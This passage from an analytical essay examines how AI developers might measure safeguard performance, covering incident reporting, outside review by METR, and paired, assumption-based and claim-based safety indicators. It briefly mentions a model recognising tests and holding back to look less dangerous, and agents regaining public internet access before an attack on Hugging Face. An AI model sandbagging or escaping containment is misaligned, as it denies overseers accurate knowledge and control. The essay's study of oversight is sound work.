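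A reader, Justin Philip Flores, raised a harder objection in a comment on Accascina's article. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray, so a pilot who doesn't report it may be caught anyway, but an AI company that doesn't report an incident usually won't be. Flores also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after that summer's disclosures. Accascina replied that a shared record would at least be better than none.

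Pilots also report for themselves, whereas SAFE's members are organisations, which would need to agree internally before they told anyone. A channel for individual staff might have revealed the takeover of the German wiki site sooner, since some OpenAI employees reportedly knew of it for weeks. Carnegie Mellon University (2026), in slides for a workshop held by NIST, the American standards agency, sees an opportunity for first-hand or anonymised accounts within a mandatory, centralised scheme. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. The two suit different events, because a government can enforce a duty to report a death that other people will know about, but has to rely on an engineer's willingness to report a near miss that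 nobody else saw.

Confidential reporting improves only the last stage of the chain. In the invented example, if everyone who linked a harm to an operator reported it, the detection rate would rise from 1 to 10 per cent, and the bound for a million clean conversations would fall from 300 to 30 per million. That is a big gain for a cheap reform. But confidential reporting would not have helped with Anthropic's breaches, since nobody knew there was anything to report. Legal reporting deadlines have the same weakness. Voluntary reports also cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows what share of events they cover. They are useful for finding out what kinds of failure exist, which an operator needs to know before it can plant realistic cases.

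### Access for outside researchers

Outsiders can look for failures that a company has missed or would prefer not to find. The UK AI Security Institute has reported an incident from its own testing of Mythos 5, which Anthropic planned to assess separately from the other four. Preparing for outside review can also uncover failures. Anthropic's staff found the January breach while gathering transcripts for METR to read.

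What outside reviewers can find and disclose depends on their agreement with the company. For its investigation of the breaches, METR has access to transcripts from outside the period when they happened, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. An earlier engagement was much narrower. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from a document that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers working on those terms can test a company's reasoning, but they cannot find an incident that the company left out of the document.

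Wide access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this investigation lasted 11 weeks and was separate from the one into the breaches. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

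Anthropic's stated reason was to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That reason would seldom apply to the number of breaches, the number of transcripts searched or the share of planted cases found. Outsiders need these figures to judge how informative a count of zero is.

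## Three proposals for redesigned indicators

Figures on past breaches and planted test cases would help outsiders judge a count of zero failures, but operators would still have to notice them. Three proposals rely less on counting failures. SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, pairs each measure of danger with a measure of the safeguard against it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, looks for signs that the assumptions behind a design no longer hold. Engineers who work on aircraft and self-driving cars attach a measurable limit to each claim in a safety case.

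Dual assurance assumes that a control and the demands on it change slowly, that a company can list the causes of failure in advance, that somebody notices failures, and that near misses are common enough to count. Each proposal drops some of these assumptions and keeps others.

### Pairing danger with protection

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's scheme. A developer first decides how much harm is acceptable, such as a less than 1 per cent chance per year of causing $500 million in damage. This is the developer's risk tolerance, a broader term than HSE's tolerance, which is a limit on a single indicator. The developer then chooses a key risk indicator, which measures danger, and a key control indicator, which measures a safeguard, and sets a threshold for each. If the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator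 must meet its own, and the developer must stop development until it does.

Their invented example concerns theft of the model. If a model solves 60 per cent of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must protect it to a defined security level to keep the risk of damage within the tolerance. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the Cybench threshold and the security level determines the third.

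OpenAI's browser test can serve as the risk indicator in a worked example of paired indicators. GPT-6 Astra ran code of its choice in 31.5 per cent of attempts on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 53.5 per cent. Let *c* be this success rate and *l* the share of attackers' requests that get past the safeguards. If harm rises in proportion to both, the risk tolerance sets a ceiling on *c* × *l*. Suppose that *l* was 2 per cent for the older model and that its risk was only just tolerable (both assumptions are invented). The ceiling is then 0.0063, so the newer model's safeguards may let through no more than 0.0063 ÷ 0.535, or 1.2 per cent, of attackers' requests. The share they must block therefore rises from 98 per cent in September to 98.8 per cent in November. A dual-assurance chart would have shown no problem if the share blocked had stayed at 98 per cent.

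The sum leaves out the number of attackers. GPT-6.2 Sol did almost as well as Astra on the test and is much cheaper, so it could attract people who can't afford Astra. A developer that set its threshold by capability alone would not account for these additional attackers.

Pairing the indicators removes part of the assumption of slow change, because a more capable model automatically needs better safeguards. But attackers can improve while the model stays the same, so Campos and colleagues want developers to keep measuring both indicators after release and to watch for outside changes, such as criminals making more use of language models.

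A developer can take both measurements in tests before release, so the pair doesn't depend on near misses or on anyone noticing them. Campos and colleagues suggest counting the jailbroken exchanges each month as one control indicator, but they offer a score on a jailbreak test as an alternative. This option is the main difference from dual assurance, which requires a count of failures in service. A developer that chose the test score would have figures from the first day, but no evidence from real use to check them against.

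That is a serious loss if the tests mislead. GPT-6.2 Astra seems better than its predecessor at recognising tests, and a model that recognises a test could hold back and look less dangerous than it is. Campos and colleagues want developers to design evaluations that give an upper bound on capability, and independent experts to check the methods. These precautions are sensible, but HSE's review also covers controls that score well and fail anyway. A developer that looked only at the pair would have no reason to start such a review.

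The scheme also still relies on a company being able to list what might go wrong. Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended attacks by testers to find dangers that nobody had predicted, but an unpredicted danger has no pair of indicators until the testers find it.

### The grading of company frameworks

In December 2025 SaferAI graded AI companies by these standards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the policy, gave their reasons and suggested an improvement.

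Total scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The "risk analysis and evaluation" part, which includes risk tolerances and paired indicators, had a median of 17 per cent. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 39 per cent on this part, the lowest such figure for any of the four parts. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance, often because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

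These scores describe documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its policy. They also acknowledge that they marked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. Their criteria follow Campos and colleagues, and the two papers share several authors, so a low mark partly reflects that a company has not adopted SaferAI's own approach. The finding about vague tolerances still holds despite this overlap. HSE would also object to vague tolerances, because managers can't act on a limit unless they can tell when someone has crossed it.

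### Watching the assumptions behind a design

Things other than capability can change after a developer designs a safeguard. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) proposes that engineers write down the assumptions that must stay true for a system to be safe. She defines a leading indicator as a warning that one of these assumptions has failed or become dangerously weak. For each indicator, staff record the assumption, how and when they will check it, and what they will do if it is false. BP, which owned the Grangemouth and Texas City plants, helped fund the research.

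In one of Leveson's examples, NASA set up an independent authority after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia to approve technical decisions that affected safety. The authority would protect astronauts only if engineers kept bringing their decisions to it, and they might stop if approval took too long. She therefore suggests tracking how long reviews take and investigating any significant increase. HSE's measure of authorised changes falls only after somebody has skipped the approval, whereas review times could rise while everyone was still following the rules. Tracking them would not catch every case. The person who got around xAI's review to change Grok's prompt may have had a motive that a faster review would not have removed.

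Leveson criticizes earlier standards for process-safety indicators, including HSE's. She argues that most treat accidents as chains of component failures and limit the search to more likely events. Estimates of likelihood can be badly wrong. Boeing expected a battery fault on its 787 once in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. Leveson instead asks only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, and ranks indicators by how severe the result would be. This approach suits AI developers, since Anthropic has declined to set numerical risk targets for lack of solid statistics.

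Anthropic's case for its misuse classifiers rests on several assumptions that fit Leveson's format. The checks and actions below are invented.

| Assumption | How to check it | When | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a universal jailbreak takes a skilled person dozens of hours | Pay testers to find one with the latest automated tools | Monthly | Restrict the riskiest subjects until staff have retrained the classifiers |
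| A beginner needs weeks of help | Repeat the weapons-planning trial with the new model unguarded | Before each release | Shorten the deadline for repairs |
| Jailbreaks make the model's answers worse | Grade the answers that each new jailbreak produces | On each report | Treat that jailbreak as an emergency |
| Working jailbreaks soon become public | Search stored conversations for earlier uses | After each repair | Spend more on looking for private ones |

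Under this scheme, news of UK AISI's automated jailbreaking technique would have been reason enough to recheck how long a jailbreak takes to find, even if nobody had used the technique against Anthropic. The classifiers' score on a stored set of old attacks would have stayed the same. A weakened assumption is a good reason to retest a control, but it doesn't always mean the control has failed. In July, for example, FAR.AI's testers failed to break the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.

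Leveson's method does the most to remove the assumption of slow change, because it is designed to detect change. She also has engineers plan "signposts", foreseeable events that trigger a fresh safety analysis. A new model release is an obvious example. The method also does not need near misses, since staff can check an assumption before anything has gone wrong.

Leveson's proposal still depends on a list, but of assumptions instead of causes of failure, and people rarely record what they take to be obvious. Leveson gives particular attention to work that two groups share, where each may think the other is responsible. Before a mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, everyone assumed the airline was training its pilots to obey the onboard collision warning rather than the air traffic controller, and apparently nobody checked. Anthropic's test machines were online because of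 a similar misunderstanding with its supplier, Irregular. If the two companies had written down who was responsible for keeping the machines offline, one of them would probably have tested the connection.

Some assumptions are also hard to check without noticing failures. For example, staff can measure how soon jailbreaks become public only for the ones they have discovered. This sample leaves out jailbreaks that stayed private, so the average delay will look shorter than it is.

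A list of assumptions can also help when a company loosens a control on purpose. Before the 1984 gas disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, managers switched off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool. The temperature then ran higher, so they raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm, which removed the early warning. A developer might likewise loosen a classifier because it blocks too many biology students, and then see fewer alerts. If staff had recorded that the monitoring team relies on those alerts, they would know to replace them.

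### Attaching limits to claims

A safety case already lists claims that must be true. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires companies to monitor these products with safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines such an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to repair its argument. A false claim means that the engineers were wrong about something, whether or not an accident has occurred.

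In slides on automated vehicles, Koopman (2021) divides the claim that a car avoids pedestrians into smaller ones, such as that it detects them and stops if it can't steer around them. One of his indicators is how often a car enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian. The count would rise whether the cause was a dirty camera, a software fault or something no engineer had imagined, so indicators of this kind depend much less on a complete list of causes.

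Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, add an exposure, the number of hours or operations over which to count. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line of the runway. If the network loses the line, the system should disengage the network. The system did so in 24 of 32 tests before service, and Denney and Pai set a limit of two failures in ten taxi operations.

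Denney and Pai then suppose that the operator wants to clear the runway faster and lets the network stay in control longer. Four of the next ten disengagements fail. Adding these results to the tests gives 30 successes in 42, so the estimated reliability falls from 75 to 71 per cent. The four failures also suggest that the runway markings are hard to see more often than expected. Together these changes raise the estimated chance that the aircraft leaves the side of the runway by about half, from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. There has been no accident, and the risk is still in the "low" category of the official scale. They call this gradual move away from the approved level of risk "practical drift".

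However, their limit of two failures in ten operations would often raise false alarms. A system just as reliable as it was in testing would exceed that limit in 47 per cent of checks.

### One claim about an AI safeguard

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case whose objective is to keep the chance of the system killing 1,000 or more people below one in 10 million a year. If *n* years without such an event give an upper bound of 3/*n* on the annual chance, confirming this by counting would take 30 million years of operation without one, so indicators have to be attached to smaller claims.

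Suppose a developer claims its safeguards block at least 95 per cent of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. Before release, the safeguards blocked 980 of 1,000 test attacks. After release, testers devise 200 fresh attacks every month, and the threshold allows no more than ten to get through. In one month 20 get through. Under Koopman and Kane's definition the claim is now false, and the developer must strengthen the safeguards or change the argument.

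If the developer pools old and new results as Denney and Pai do, the result is 1,160 blocked out of 1,200, or 96.7 per cent, and the claim appears to hold. At the same monthly rate, the pooled figure would take three months to fall to 95 per cent. The share that gets through has risen fivefold, from 2 to 10 per cent, but by only about two-thirds in the pooled estimate. Pooling works if the tests before release represent what happens later, which Denney and Pai say the safety case must demonstrate. When attackers keep inventing methods, pooling again relies on the assumption that change is slow.

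One remedy is to react faster to bad results than to good ones. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, raise confidence in a claim gradually while an indicator stays within its threshold, and cut it as soon as the indicator breaches the threshold. They tested the rule on traffic-cone detection software that had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in earlier tests. For an AI safeguard, the rule would lower confidence after a bad month even if the safeguard had a long good record.

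But their test took place in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known and missed cones can be counted. An AI operator has that knowledge only for attacks it planted itself. Herd and colleagues calculate a degree of belief by dividing the number of successes by the total number of observations plus two. A monitor that detected no failures in 1,000 observations would therefore support a belief of 99.8 per cent, even if it could not detect failures. Herley rejects the inference that an absence of detected failures means success.

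Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can be false while its indicator looks fine. They propose further indicators to check the existing ones, including one that raises an alarm when a major claim fails and none of the indicators on smaller claims gave a warning. This resembles HSE's comparison of leading and lagging measures and has the same weakness, because somebody has to notice that the major claim has failed.

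Another of their checks is whether the response to a breach prevented a repeat, which a developer can measure more easily. OpenAI's response to the earlier alert would have failed this check when its agents got back onto the public internet a day after the restart of 7 July 2026. OpenAI would then have needed tighter restrictions before the attack on Hugging Face began.

Monitoring claims also helps with model updates. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 has companies record which version of the product each measurement came from and consider whether an update calls for new indicators. AI developers could adopt both rules with little effort. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on the decision to release a model and contain little evidence from the rest of the model's life. The misuse safety case of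 Clymer and colleagues is a partial exception because it includes a monthly forecast.

### Who sets the thresholds

All three proposals need someone to set a threshold, often without data. Campos and colleagues admit that current methods can't rigorously show that a threshold keeps risk within the tolerance. The 98.8 per cent in the worked pair is that precise only because it was calculated from invented figures. A rough threshold can still be useful if the company treats a breach as a reason to investigate, but a result just inside the threshold doesn't prove safety.

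Commercial pressure is harder to deal with. HSE relies on the management team to set tolerances, but an AI company's managers also gain from lenient ones. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero for involving internal auditors. Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle set the risk tolerance, as they do for aircraft. In a scheme for automated vehicles from TRL, a British transport research organisation, the regulator is responsible for developing safety targets and thresholds in consultation with the manufacturer.

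Enforcing companies' own promises could make the problem worse. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking the framework it published, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company runs much less risk by promising to act "as appropriate" than by publishing a precise threshold that the state can enforce.

Once a company has a threshold, its staff will work to meet it, possibly without making the system safer. They could train the classifiers on the monthly test attacks or hire less inventive testers. They could also redefine failure. In the taxiing example, the operator could have declared the slower disengagements acceptable and counted no failures. Denney and Pai rule this out by counting failures against the original requirement, even after the operator relaxes the control. An AI developer could likewise keep the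 same definition of a harmful answer when it scores a new classifier. It could also pay outsiders to write the attacks.

Some AI companies have published figures that resemble indicators with tolerances. Anthropic's forecast of how often effective public jailbreaks will be available includes a quantity and a limit, but the company has not published how large a "meaningful change" must be before it has to act. OpenAI's reported disclosure targets are 6 and 12 business days, which outsiders can check against dates, but OpenAI decides when an incident is ready and how much investigation it needs.
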